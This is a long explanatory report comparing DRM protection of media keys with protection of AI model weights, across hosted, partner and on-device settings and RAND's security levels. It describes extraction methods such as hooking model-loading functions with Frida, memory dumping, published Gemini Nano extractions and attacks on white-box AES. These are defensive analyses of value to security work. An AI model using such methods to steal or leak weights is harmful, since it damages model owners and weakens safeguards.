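# How protecting neural network weights differs from protecting media keys

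## Media keys, model weights and how each is used

Digital rights management (DRM) is the set of technical measures publishers use to control what customers can do with films, music, games and books. Most DRM systems rely on encryption. The publisher scrambles the work, sells or rents out the scrambled copy, and lets only approved players hold the short secret numbers, or keys, that unscramble it. The weights of a neural network are the numbers it learns in training, often many billions of them, and anyone who has them and the matching code can run the model. A company that wants to sell the use of a model while keeping the model to itself therefore has a problem similar to a film studio's. The two problems have become more alike since 2025, when developers of leading closed models (models whose weights the developer keeps secret) began to let those models run on machines in customers' own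 buildings.

### From disc to screen

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs, is a useful example because its designers published it. Eight companies, including Intel, Microsoft, Sony and Disney, put their names to the specification, and a licensing body, AACS LA, issues the keys. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) lists aims that include a publicly known cipher, access for licensed players only, a restricted list of outputs, and a way to shut out a single player whose keys have leaked. The cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) with 128-bit keys. Anyone can study how the system works, so protecting the film depends on keeping the keys secret. In this report, "media key" means any short secret of this kind, in AACS or elsewhere, and "AACS Media Key" means the specific key that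 has that name within AACS.

AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Pre-recorded Video Book* (2012) requires the disc maker to encrypt the film with a random 128-bit title key. Players need the title key to decrypt the film, so the disc carries it, encrypted under another key made from the AACS Media Key and the Volume ID. AACS LA supplies the AACS Media Key. The Volume ID is an unpredictable number that the pressing plant writes onto the disc in a form that consumer recorders cannot reproduce, so a bit-for-bit copy on a blank disc lacks it. The disc also carries a block of data called the Media Key Block, from which a licensed player can work out the AACS Media Key.

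The player's half of the bargain is a set of 253 device keys, which the manufacturer builds in. At 16 bytes each they come to about four kilobytes. When a disc goes in, the player does the following:

1. It processes the Media Key Block with its device keys and obtains the AACS Media Key, Km.
2. It combines that key with the Volume ID to get a "volume unique key": Kvu = AES-G(Km, Volume ID).
3. It uses Kvu to decrypt the title key, Kt.
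4. It uses Kt to decrypt the film.

The second step uses AES-G, a one-way function built from AES. AES-G(x, y) decrypts y with AES under the key x, then combines the result bit by bit with y. Because the function is one-way, somebody who learns Kvu cannot work back to Km. AACS LA can also add a step with a second set of 256 "sequence keys" to help trace leaks.

Encrypting the film with one key, and that key with others, lets the disc maker use a single key for the bulky film that every licensed player can recover with its own secret keys. It also lets AACS LA change which players can play future discs by changing only the Media Key Block on those discs, which is how it revokes device keys.

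The video is still compressed after the fourth step. The player decodes it into frames and sends them to the display over an approved connection. When the viewer removes the disc, the player must discard the title key and the intermediate values.

Ordinary encryption protects two people who trust each other from an eavesdropper. In DRM, the customer who has paid for the film and is entitled to watch it is also the person the studio suspects of wanting to copy it. That customer owns the player, can open it, and can take as long as they like. While the film plays, the title key and the film are both somewhere inside the machine in readable form, or plaintext. AACS LA requires manufacturers to treat device keys as highly confidential, but a manufacturer has little control over a machine after selling it. The designers also wanted AACS to work on general-purpose computers, where the owner can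 run any other program alongside the player. By early 2007, hobbyists had used debuggers to read title keys from the memory of running player software.

### From storage to output

A neural network runs by doing a long series of calculations, mostly multiplication and addition, and its weights, also called parameters, are fixed numbers used in those calculations. The research organisation RAND (2024) focuses on securing the weights because producing them requires so much spending on computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids these expenses. According to RAND, the thief then needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning how the network's layers fit together. RAND puts the cost of running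 the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. A language model with 70 billion weights, for example, is kept on a storage system as files containing large tables of numbers. A server reads the files and copies the tables into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic. When a user sends a question, software splits it into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The accelerators multiply those lists by the tables of weights, one layer after another, and the last layer produces a score for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until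 the answer is complete. Some designs use every weight in every round. Others pass each token through only part of the network, but the server still needs the rest available for later tokens. The weights do not change during this process, and the user receives text.

The size of the file is easy to work out: the number of weights times the bytes that each one occupies. Two bytes per weight is a common choice, so

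70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes (GB).

A 128-bit media key takes up 16 bytes. The weights in this example are nearly nine billion times as large. An accelerator with 80 GB of memory cannot hold them, so at least two have to share the work. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, a form of quantisation, loses some accuracy but shrinks the file to 35 GB. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs two terabytes, which agrees with RAND's description of frontier models, the most capable of their time, as reaching terabytes. A thousand-word answer from a model takes up about six kilobytes.

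### Whose machine it is

How much the AI developer's problem resembles the film studio's depends on who controls the computer that runs the model. There are three broad cases.

In the hosted setting, the weights stay on the owner's servers. Customers send questions over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies, and receive the outputs. Google serves its Gemini models this way from its data centres. Customers never hold the weights, even in encrypted form, so the threats are intruders and the owner's staff. RAND notes that a commercial model has to be reachable online almost all the time, which limits how thoroughly the owner can isolate the servers. It also notes that few of the many people who use the weights need to read the whole file freely, so the owner can put a narrow, copy-resistant interface in front of it.

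In the partner setting, the weights are on another organisation's servers. For example, OpenAI's models run on Amazon Bedrock, a service that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses to rent out access to models. OpenAI (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that its models had been there for less than six months. The two companies have a contract and both want to prevent theft, but the machines, buildings and technicians are Amazon's.

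Some of those servers now stand on the customer's premises. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, reports that Anthropic's Claude models will run inside customers' own data centres for the first time, in installations called AWS AI Factories. The customer provides the space and electricity, while AWS installs and runs the equipment and commits to meeting security requirements that Anthropic sets. Anthropic therefore owns the weights, AWS operates the machines, and the customer has access to the building. The installations will offer large models as well as small ones. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) lists Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable in a limited number of regions. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's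 models are coming to the same installations.

TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described that model, due on customers' premises in 2025, as the first proprietary frontier model that an organisation could run there. Anthropic and OpenAI did not then allow this for their latest models. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, by Google vice-president Sambi (2026), distinguishes the two versions that Google now sells by their hardware. The "air-gapped" version has no outside connection and runs on equipment that Google supplies. The "connected" version runs on the customer's own hardware, while Google manages the software. Both belong to the partner setting, since the weights are on another organisation's premises and servers. But in the connected version the customer also owns the machine, as a film buyer owns the player, and Google's contract is with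 the same party that the protection has to keep out.

In the device setting, the weights are stored on an end user's machine, such as a phone, laptop or camera. Gemini Nano, for example, is a small model that Google built to run on phones. The developer may never see the machine again, and its owner can copy the storage, install other software or take the hardware apart unobserved. DRM was developed for this setting rather than the other two.

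### At rest, in transit and in use

Encryption can cover data at three stages, and a claim that somebody's weights are "encrypted" means little until one knows which.

Encryption at rest protects stored data, such as the film on a disc or a file of weights on a server's drive. A thief who takes the drive but not the key cannot use the data. Encryption in transit protects data while it is being sent, and the receiver decrypts it on arrival. In a personal computer, the disc drive and the player program are separate components with a cable between them, so AACS LA's common cryptographic rules provide for the two to authenticate each other and for the drive to encrypt what it sends. Weights need this protection mainly when they are sent from the developer to a partner's data centre, or from a storage system to the servers that run inference.

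Neither kind helps once the computation begins. For example, the documentation for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running neural networks on devices outside the data centre, advises developers to keep the model encrypted on the device and decrypt it only when the program needs it. But the runtime cannot load an encrypted model, so the sample program decrypts the weights into a temporary block of memory and passes the plaintext to the runtime. Anyone who can read that memory at that moment can get the model, however strong the cipher on the stored file.

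Encryption in use tries to close this gap. The phrase is a little loose, because in the commercial products that go by it the circuits doing the multiplication still work on plain numbers. What the designers change is who else can see them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that should keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator, and the trade calls the use of such areas confidential computing. A confidential virtual machine puts a whole simulated computer, operating system included, inside one. Google's on-premises product supports this on GPUs as well as on central processors, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. That matters for weights, since the GPU is where most of the multiplication happens. (Players that have no such hardware to lean on often use white-box cryptography, software that decrypts while hiding the key from someone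 inspecting the running program.)

A developer who sends weights to a distant machine also needs some assurance that the protected area is real and that the right software is inside it. This is usually done through remote attestation, in which the processor produces a signed report identifying itself and the software it has loaded. A service elsewhere checks the report, typically before releasing the key to the weights. For the connected version of Gemini, attestation places several requirements on the customer. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the models live inside confidential virtual machines and run only on a hardware configuration that Google has certified. Google Cloud also requires a constant internet connection to maintain attestation and a subscription to an Intel service that takes part in the checks. The air-gapped version, which cannot have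 such a connection, runs on hardware that Google supplies.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for its own confidential-computing platform sets out the resulting division of trust by role. The platform operator manages the physical host, firmware, network, storage and incident response, and everyone relies on the operator to start the system correctly and keep it available. However, the operator must never obtain unencrypted weights, the model's keys or the decrypted contents of memory. A DRM engineer would find this requirement familiar, because it asks someone to run a machine without being able to read the data it processes.

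Amazon promises "Zero Operator Access" for its AI Factories, relying on a hardware system called Nitro v7. It presents this chiefly as a way to keep customers' prompts and outputs out of reach of both AWS and Anthropic. Anthropic seems to have had its own interest in the hardware. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, Amazon gives Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run on customers' premises.

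Developers making such decisions can draw on decades of experience with DRM, much of it unhappy, if that experience applies to weights. Weights and media keys appear to differ in whether a machine can use them without exposing them, in their size, in how much an incomplete or imitated copy is worth, in how long a leak does damage, and in whether the owner can revoke or trace what has leaked. For each property, the questions are whether the difference is real and whether it favours the owner of the weights or the thief. The answers may differ between a server in Google's own data centre, a rack in a bank's basement and a phone.

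## Weights compared with the key, the film and the player

Whether these differences are real depends partly on which part of a DRM system one compares with the weights. The key is the obvious choice, because keys and weights must both be kept secret. Weights also have something in common with the film and the player in a Blu-ray system.

### Key, film or player

Machines use media keys and model weights constantly, but nobody outside the machine needs to see either. A film's viewer wants the picture rather than the title key, and someone who asks a chatbot a question has no use for a table of 70 billion numbers. In both cases the owner would like a sealed device that uses the secret without ever releasing it. Such devices exist for keys. Banks use hardware security modules, which encrypt or sign data with a key held inside and return only the result. In 2024, RAND recommended developing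 an equivalent for weights, with an interface made for machine learning.

Weights are valuable in themselves to anyone with a computer that can run them, whereas a title key is a random number that is worthless without the encrypted film. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a thief with a frontier model's weight file can run the model at once, or fine-tune it (train it a little further for a new purpose), without doing any research. Their paper is about the techniques and know-how behind better models, which are closer to a media key in one respect, because an engineer can memorize an idea or give it away in conversation but could not do the same with 140 GB of weights.

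In this comparison, the weights also correspond to the film, because they are what the encryption keys unlock. Owners encrypt stored weights, and RAND recommends holding the encryption keys in a dedicated key management system. Those keys are short, random and replaceable, like a title key. If the weights were treated as the key, the actual keys would have no counterpart.

Weights look much more like the film than the key. Both weights and films cost a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy. The owner stores both encrypted under a short key, and both are in plaintext inside a machine when used. Some supposed differences between weights and DRM disappear in this comparison. Weights are billions of times as large as a 128-bit key, but a 70-billion-weight model at four bits per weight would fit on a two-layer Blu-ray disc, which holds 50 GB. A licensing body can shut a leaked device key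 out of future discs, but nobody can recall a stolen model or a copied film.

The film is still an imperfect match for weights. A studio wants millions of people to see the whole film and objects only to copying, while the developer of a closed model does not want any outsider to see the weights. Anyone can watch a copied film, but a thief needs suitable software and enough accelerators to run stolen weights. The thief can then alter the model, for instance by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests, whereas a copied film stays the same.

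In use, a model behaves like a player: something goes in, something comes out, and the user need not know how. That makes weights look like software, which might be good news for their owners. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a paper written at Microsoft in 2002, thought software easier to protect than films or music. A vendor can bind a program to one computer by making it check for a particular network card or a plug-in device called a dongle. The vendor then only has to make the check hard to remove, whereas a DRM system for passive content must also hide secret keys. (They added that hackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then.)

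Weights contain no such check. They are a table that other software reads, so a thief can run them without the owner's software. For example, Google's phone model Gemini Nano also runs in the Chrome browser, but a copy of its weights works without Chrome. On Hugging Face, a site where people share models, an upload titled *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* gives the Windows folder where Chrome keeps the weights and includes instructions for running them with Google's MediaPipe toolkit. So although weights do a player's job, their owner has to protect them as a studio protects a film.

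### Selling answers and keeping the model

The largest difference between a model and a film is what the customer must receive. A film's viewer has to receive the film itself, while a model's user needs only the output. Even a streaming service sends every frame to the viewer's device, and if that device were perfectly sealed, someone could still point a camera at its screen. When a law firm asks a model to summarize a contract, the answer takes up a few kilobytes and the weights stay where they are. The owner can therefore sell answers for years without any customer holding a copy of the model. The closest equivalent in entertainment is a video game that runs on a distant server and sends the customer moving pictures of the game, but not the program.

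Hosting also lets the owner limit its own staff to using the weights through the copy-resistant interface that RAND recommends. A studio can restrict its staff in the same way, but it cannot restrict its customers to a narrow interface, because they paid for the frames.

A hosted model still leaks some information through its outputs, and a rival can train an imitation on enough of them. People can also get into the service without permission. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that an unauthorised third party had gained access, reportedly by guessing the model's location, to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had held back as too dangerous to release. Although the headline uses the word "leaked", the article describes unauthorised access. An intruder can use a hosted model until the owner notices and closes the route, as with a stolen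 streaming password, whereas someone who has copied the weights can keep using them.

Despite this advantage, developers let weights leave their servers because some customers cannot send their data to the model. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) lists Google's reasons for offering Gemini on customers' premises as regulation, latency (the delay while data go back and forth), data volume and sovereignty, meaning a government's or company's wish to keep data under its own control and its own country's laws. Organisations with these constraints had previously been limited to open-source models. Cirrascale, a cloud company that sells Gemini on separate machines, cites data residency, latency and compliance. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists several Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI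 among the early users.

The owner of the weights gives up physical control of the machine. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that the Cirrascale version puts the full model on an eight-GPU server that belongs to Cirrascale or the customer and can run with no connection to Google. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, says the weights exist only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. He also says that tampering shuts the machine down and leaves a marker, and that the machine then has to go back to one of the companies involved. These are a seller's descriptions of the safeguards, not the results of an attack on them. The arrangement also puts Google in the film studio's position, and Google cannot watch for an attack while the server is disconnected.

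A server that keeps a bank's data under its own government's jurisdiction puts the model's weights there too. Driggers mentioned customers in smaller countries where Google has no cloud facilities and the law forbids data to leave. Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights in secret, but RAND warns that protection becomes much harder in a country whose intelligence services routinely use state powers on their own soil.

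### The darknet assumptions

Biddle and colleagues also offered an explanation of why DRM tends to fail, and people still use it to argue that any protected file will get out in the end. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share copies, from peer-to-peer networks to burned discs and passwords sent by email. They made three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed object in a form they can copy.
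2. Users will copy an object if doing so is possible and interesting.
3. High-bandwidth connections link the users to one another.

If these hold, the skill of the average customer hardly matters, because one expert defeats the protection and everybody else downloads the result. Stronger DRM can delay the first copy, but it does nothing to stop the copies that follow.

Biddle and colleagues used "widely distributed" to mean sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and they expressly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. Weights in the hosted setting are an industrial secret. Customers get no copy, and the people who can reach one are employees whom the owner can monitor. The first assumption therefore fails, though the weights could still leak. Biddle and colleagues also allowed for works that leak before anyone has applied copy protection. Developers face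 a similar danger because weights pass through training, research and internal use as well as the public service, and RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data among the routes an attacker could use.

On devices, the first assumption holds as the paper states it. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* describes a deployment, including Gemini Nano, that reaches hundreds of millions of devices. Chrome downloads the multi-gigabyte weights file to desktop computers by default, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), so users can get it without breaking into anything. A user called wave-on-discord posted another copy of the model, a 1.78 GB file, on Hugging Face in *gemini-nano*.

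Apps that try to hide their models have fared little better. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) found 1,468 phone apps that ran models on the device, of which 602 (41 per cent) stored them without protection. A simple attack on the protected apps, of a kind any phone owner could manage, recovered models from memory in plaintext. Because app makers often reuse the same model, the 18 distinct models extracted affected 347 apps. The figures are old, but *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on watermarking such models, still cites findings that most on-device models lack protection.

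The partner setting is harder to classify. The recipients are identifiable companies and agencies with contracts to lose. Biddle and colleagues thought goods sold to corporations were less exposed for roughly this reason, since corporations mostly try to stay legal and police their own networks. But an employee can leak a model even when the recipient acts in good faith. When RAND reported in 2024, it knew of one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had given to approved researchers, and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Those recipients could read the model files. The sealed hardware now sold for on-premises models is meant to prevent this, so whether the first assumption holds for partners depends on whether that hardware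 works.

The second assumption, that people will copy what interests them, is weaker for large models than for films. In 2002 a person had to be very determined or very short of money to download a film that cost a few dollars to rent. Ordinary users of a large model have similarly little reason to copy it today. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills the memory of 25 accelerators of 80 GB, while renting access to such a model can cost a fraction of a cent per answer. Biddle and colleagues listed "ubiquitous rendering devices" among the things a darknet needs, but hardware that can run the largest models is not ubiquitous. This is an advantage for the owner, although a single thief with a rack of accelerators could serve the model to many other people.

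It also changes which attackers remain a concern. Studios can win back some pirates by being cheap and convenient, as the darknet paper recommended. People who still want a hosted model's weights want something the service won't sell at any price, such as unmonitored use or a rival's technical lead. By contrast, anyone with a laptop can run small models on their own device, and few people need a stolen copy of something that comes free with a browser, although some did copy Gemini Nano.

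The assumption about bandwidth has held up best. When it was made, many internet users still had 56-kilobit modems, which would have taken about 231 days to send 140 GB. At 100 megabits a second, it takes a little over three hours. But the assumption concerns the links between users, over which a copy spreads after it leaks. If the model is hosted, a thief must first send the file out over the owner's connection, where an egress limit can slow the transfer. Someone copying a model from their own phone or laptop faces no such limit.

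Even where the darknet paper's assumptions fail, a model's owner may still be at risk. The paper explains how a work reaches a large public, but an intelligence service that steals a model does not need to distribute it and has strong reasons to keep the copy to itself.

### Pirates, criminals and states

The hobbyists who read title keys out of player software in 2007 were working on machines they owned. For its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to a model's weights. A DRM engineer would recognise a few of them, such as penetrating protected hardware or reading secrets from side channels like a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Many of the others are ways of reaching a machine the attacker does not own, such as stealing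 an employee's password, compromising a supplier, bribing or extorting staff, getting an accomplice hired, and even armed break-in or military takeover. A thief who wants hosted weights may need most of a long campaign to gain the access to a machine that a film pirate has from the start.

RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by what they can put into a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse these definitions.

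| Category | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
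| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders are in OC3 even though a disgruntled employee has far less money than a crime syndicate, because defending against either takes a similar investment. Film pirates would mostly fall in the first three rows. Attackers in the last two have legal cover, the power to intercept communications, and stocks of software flaws that nobody else has found. The experts estimate that eight of the 38 vectors are out of reach for everyone below OC4.

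There is some evidence that states are interested in model weights. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* cites warnings from FBI officials that China and other states are targeting American AI companies, and describes unreleased weights as high-value targets. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

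Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, with a list of measures that should probably be enough to stop it. The demands rise steeply:

- SL2 consists largely of good industry practice, such as guarded data centres and a limited number of monitored copies. Insiders are outside its threat model.
- SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, tighter control over who can interact with the weights, and two independent layers of security.
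- SL4 requires four layers, with hardware limits on the rate of output and confidential computing to protect weights in use.
- SL5 requires eight layers and, except for the copies in production use, storage on a network with no outside connection.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND has since published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which proposes purpose-built data centres that would meet the standard. The design uses data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. Its trade-offs include limited connectivity and fixed software.

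The levels organise expert judgement, and the experts agreed less as the attackers got stronger. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

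SL2 requires weights to be stored only on servers, so a model on a phone cannot get past SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs, however well its software hides the file. This result does not depend on those disputes. RAND wrote the benchmarks for frontier models, not small ones like Gemini Nano, but the rule explains why the difference between the two kinds of model matters so much.

### A few copies or millions

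The hosted setting has few copies and powerful enemies, and the device setting has a great many copies and mostly weak ones. To compare them, suppose that each of *n* copies has the same chance *p* of leaking in a year and that the leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Every copy contains the same model, so one leak is enough to expose it. The more copies there are, the better each one has to be protected, as some invented figures illustrate. If a single site holds the weights and has a 5 per cent risk of a leak, the overall risk is 5 per cent. With twenty partner sites at 1 per cent each, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent. With a million phones at one in a million each, it is 63 per cent, and with a hundred million phones a leak is practically certain.

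In practice the leaks are not independent, because copies that rely on the same hardware share its flaws. Biddle and colleagues used the phrase "break once, break everywhere" for DRM schemes in which what someone learns by cracking one player lets them crack the others, as happened with DVDs. Designers can give each player different secrets so that cracking one doesn't expose the rest. This helps a studio, which has other films to protect and can shut the broken player out of them. It helps a model's owner much less, because the first broken device already yields the whole model.

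The two settings also face essentially the same attackers, since an intelligence service that can break into a data centre can also buy a phone. Strong attackers stand out in the hosted setting because security stops the weak ones and the models there are worth more. For the same model, a few well-guarded copies are safer than millions of exposed ones in every row of the table. This looks like a trade-off only because developers put small models on phones and keep their best ones on servers. The loss of Gemini Nano, for example, harmed Google somewhat but did not give anyone a frontier model.

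The two kinds of loss also differ in who ends up with the model. A copy taken from a device tends to appear on a public website, where the owner can see it. A copy stolen by a state may go only to that government, and the owner may not find out, since most intrusions by state groups go undiscovered for years, according to RAND. Keeping only a few copies with careful holders makes theft less likely but no easier to notice.

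Partner sites are the difficult case because they hold a valuable model in a growing number of copies. Security varies widely among them. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs nuclear weapons, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. An article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* says an OpenAI representative arrived there under armed guard with the weights in locked metal briefcases. CSIS worries that putting commercial AI next to nuclear research gives an intruder two reasons to target the site. At the other end of the range is a single Gemini server in a company's own building. A thief can choose between such sites, so strong security at one doesn't protect the copies at the others. RAND makes the same point about stray copies, since a thief can take the weights from the least secure one however thorough the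 rest of the security is.

In an essay published by the think tank IFP, researchers behind the RAND report argue that AI models will also make adversaries with fewer resources increasingly capable, and they call for a national sprint towards SL5. If one person with a good model can do work that once took ten professionals several months, sites built to stop opportunists will face attackers as capable as a criminal syndicate used to be. An owner with a handful of data centres can rebuild them to a higher standard, but if the model runs in hundreds of other organisations' server rooms, the owner has to get each of them to do it.

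## Plaintext during computation

An AI company that puts its weights in someone else's building would like the machine there to use them without ever holding them in readable form. Media keys have less of an advantage over weights here than it first appears. DRM companies use white-box cryptography to keep keys out of readable memory, but attackers have recovered the key from every published white-box version of a standard cipher. Even an unbreakable version would do little for weights, because it would hide the decryption key but still output the weights in readable form.

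### Hiding a key in tables

An ordinary AES program keeps its key in memory, where the owner of the machine can read it with a debugger. In 2002 Stanley Chow and three colleagues designed a version of AES in which the key never appears. *A Tutorial on White-box AES* (Muir, 2013) explains the construction step by step.

AES processes 16 bytes of data at a time, in ten rounds. In each round it combines every data byte x with a secret byte k derived from the key, using an operation called exclusive-or (written ⊕), which flips the bits of x wherever k has a one. It then replaces the result using a substitution table S, which is public. The designer knows k, and so can work out the outcome of both steps for all 256 values of x and store the answers in a new table:

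T(x) = S(x ⊕ k).

The program looks up T(x) without using k directly. This alone does not hide k, because T(0) is S(k), and anyone can invert S to recover k.

Chow and colleagues therefore scrambled the tables. The designer picks random reversible substitutions, called encodings, and instead of T stores

T′ = g ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹,

which undoes the encoding f, applies T and then applies the encoding g. The table that comes next, R, becomes R′ = h ∘ R ∘ g⁻¹, so it starts by undoing g. When the program uses one after the other, g cancels out:

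R′ ∘ T′ = h ∘ (R ∘ T) ∘ f⁻¹.

The result is correct, but the unscrambled value between the two tables never appears in memory. Each scrambled table is consistent with all 256 possible values of k, so an attacker who studies only that table learns nothing about the key byte. The full design also includes the AES step that mixes bytes with one another, and adds further random mixing.

### How the designs fared

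The weakness was in how the tables fit together. In *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (2005), Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi treated the tables for a round as a single function, choosing its inputs and observing its outputs. By varying one input byte and holding the others fixed, they worked out the encodings, first approximately and then exactly. Doing this for three consecutive rounds gave them the whole key. The tables occupy 770,048 bytes, about 48,000 times the size of the key they hide, but the attack takes fewer than 2³⁰ steps (about a billion), which a PC can complete in minutes. Chow's similar design for DES, an older cipher, had been broken even sooner.

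That attack depended on understanding the design, but a later method, differential computation analysis, does not. Bos and Michiels, two of its inventors, adapted it from attacks that measure a smart card's power consumption. In the software version, the attacker runs the program many times on known inputs and records what it reads from memory and writes to it. The attacker then tries all 256 possible values for one byte of the key, using each to calculate an intermediate value for every input. The results for the correct byte should match the recordings best. Repeating this for all 16 bytes takes 4,096 guesses, compared with 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

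Makers of smart cards resist such attacks by mixing random numbers into the calculation, but someone who controls the whole machine can switch off the source of randomness. Bos and Michiels report that the method extracted the key from all publicly available white-box implementations. They could not test commercial products because, as far as they knew, no company had offered one as a public challenge. In *White-Box Cryptography* (2017), Bos, Hubain and colleagues added another largely automatic attack, which disturbs the calculation at chosen moments and uses the faulty results to find the key.

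Companies kept using white-box products, often with secret designs of their own. The WhibOx contests tested such designs publicly. Anyone could submit a program with a hidden key, without explaining how it worked, and anyone could attack it. WhibOx (2019) cites demand from DRM and mobile payments and the difficulty of designing anything scientifically sound as reasons for holding the contests.

| Contest | Hidden key | Entries | Outcome |
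|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | All fell; the best lasted 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | Three survived the contest and fell afterwards |
| 2021 | Digital signature | 97 | All fell within two days |
| 2024 | Digital signature | 47 | All fell; the best lasted almost five days |

*Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) reports that 86 per cent of the 2017 contest entries lasted less than a day. The same three researchers broke the 2019 survivors by tracing which intermediate values the programs combined. The 2021 result appears in *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021), a paper on breaking software that handles encrypted chip designs. WhibOx (2024) credited one team, mostly from Germany's federal office for information security, with 46 breaks in the most recent contest.

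These results do not show that every commercial product is weak, because vendors can add other defences and a contest entry has to be open to everyone. A delay of a few weeks can also be worth paying for if the key will soon change. But hiding a media key in software on an attacker's machine only makes it harder to find than it would be in open memory, so weights lose little protection if they cannot be hidden in the same way.

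### What a perfect white box would leave exposed

Suppose somebody built a white-box decryptor that nobody could break. The owner of a model with 70 billion weights encrypts them and ships them to a customer along with the decryptor. When the customer starts the model, the decryptor outputs 140 GB of plaintext weights, because the accelerators need the actual numbers to multiply by. An attacker can copy those weights without extracting the key.

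The same is true of films. A perfect white box in a player would conceal the title key but still output decrypted video. Hiding the keys still helps a studio, because a device key unlocks many films and a 16-byte title key is much easier to share than a film. It helps a model's owner less, because the key may protect only one model and the thief wants the model itself.

OpenVINO's documentation suggests using protected hardware to guard the decryption secrets and tie them to one device, but that would secure only the key. In the sample program, the user supplies the password, so the encryption can stop someone who steals the device but not a dishonest customer.

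*Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of an Android component that runs AI models on the phone, explains how an attacker can capture the decrypted model. Encryption hides the model from somebody searching the phone's storage, and so does downloading the model afresh each time. However, the program must eventually pass the model to the software that runs it. An attacker with full control of the phone can attach a tool such as Frida, which inserts code into running programs, to the function that loads the model, and save a copy as it goes past. Most such software is open source, so the right function is fairly easy to find. (SafetyCore's own model needed no such effort, since it could be recovered from storage.)

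A designer might try to treat the weights as Chow treated the key, by folding them into scrambled tables that produce only answers. One obstacle is the size of the tables, because if they grew in the same proportion as they did for AES, 140 GB of weights would become about 6.7 million gigabytes. That figure only gives a sense of scale, since a neural network is not a cipher and a special design might do better. The larger obstacle is what cryptographers call code lifting, which is copying the whole program to use elsewhere. *How Not to Protect Your IP* explains that a white-box program has to resist this as well as key extraction. A thief who copied a neural network's scrambled tables would have a working model without learning any of the original weights.

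### A few frames and a whole model

At any moment, a player exposes a much smaller share of a film than a server exposes of a model. The player decrypts the film piece by piece and discards each piece after showing it. A two-hour film has 172,800 frames at 24 frames a second. If the player holds 30 decoded frames at a time, someone who copies its memory once gets about one frame in 6,000 and has to keep recording to get the rest. Someone who copies the memory of the accelerators running a model gets the whole model from a single copy.

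The film loses its advantage if the thief finds the title key, which is also in memory. That is why DRM designers put so much effort into hiding this 16-byte key.

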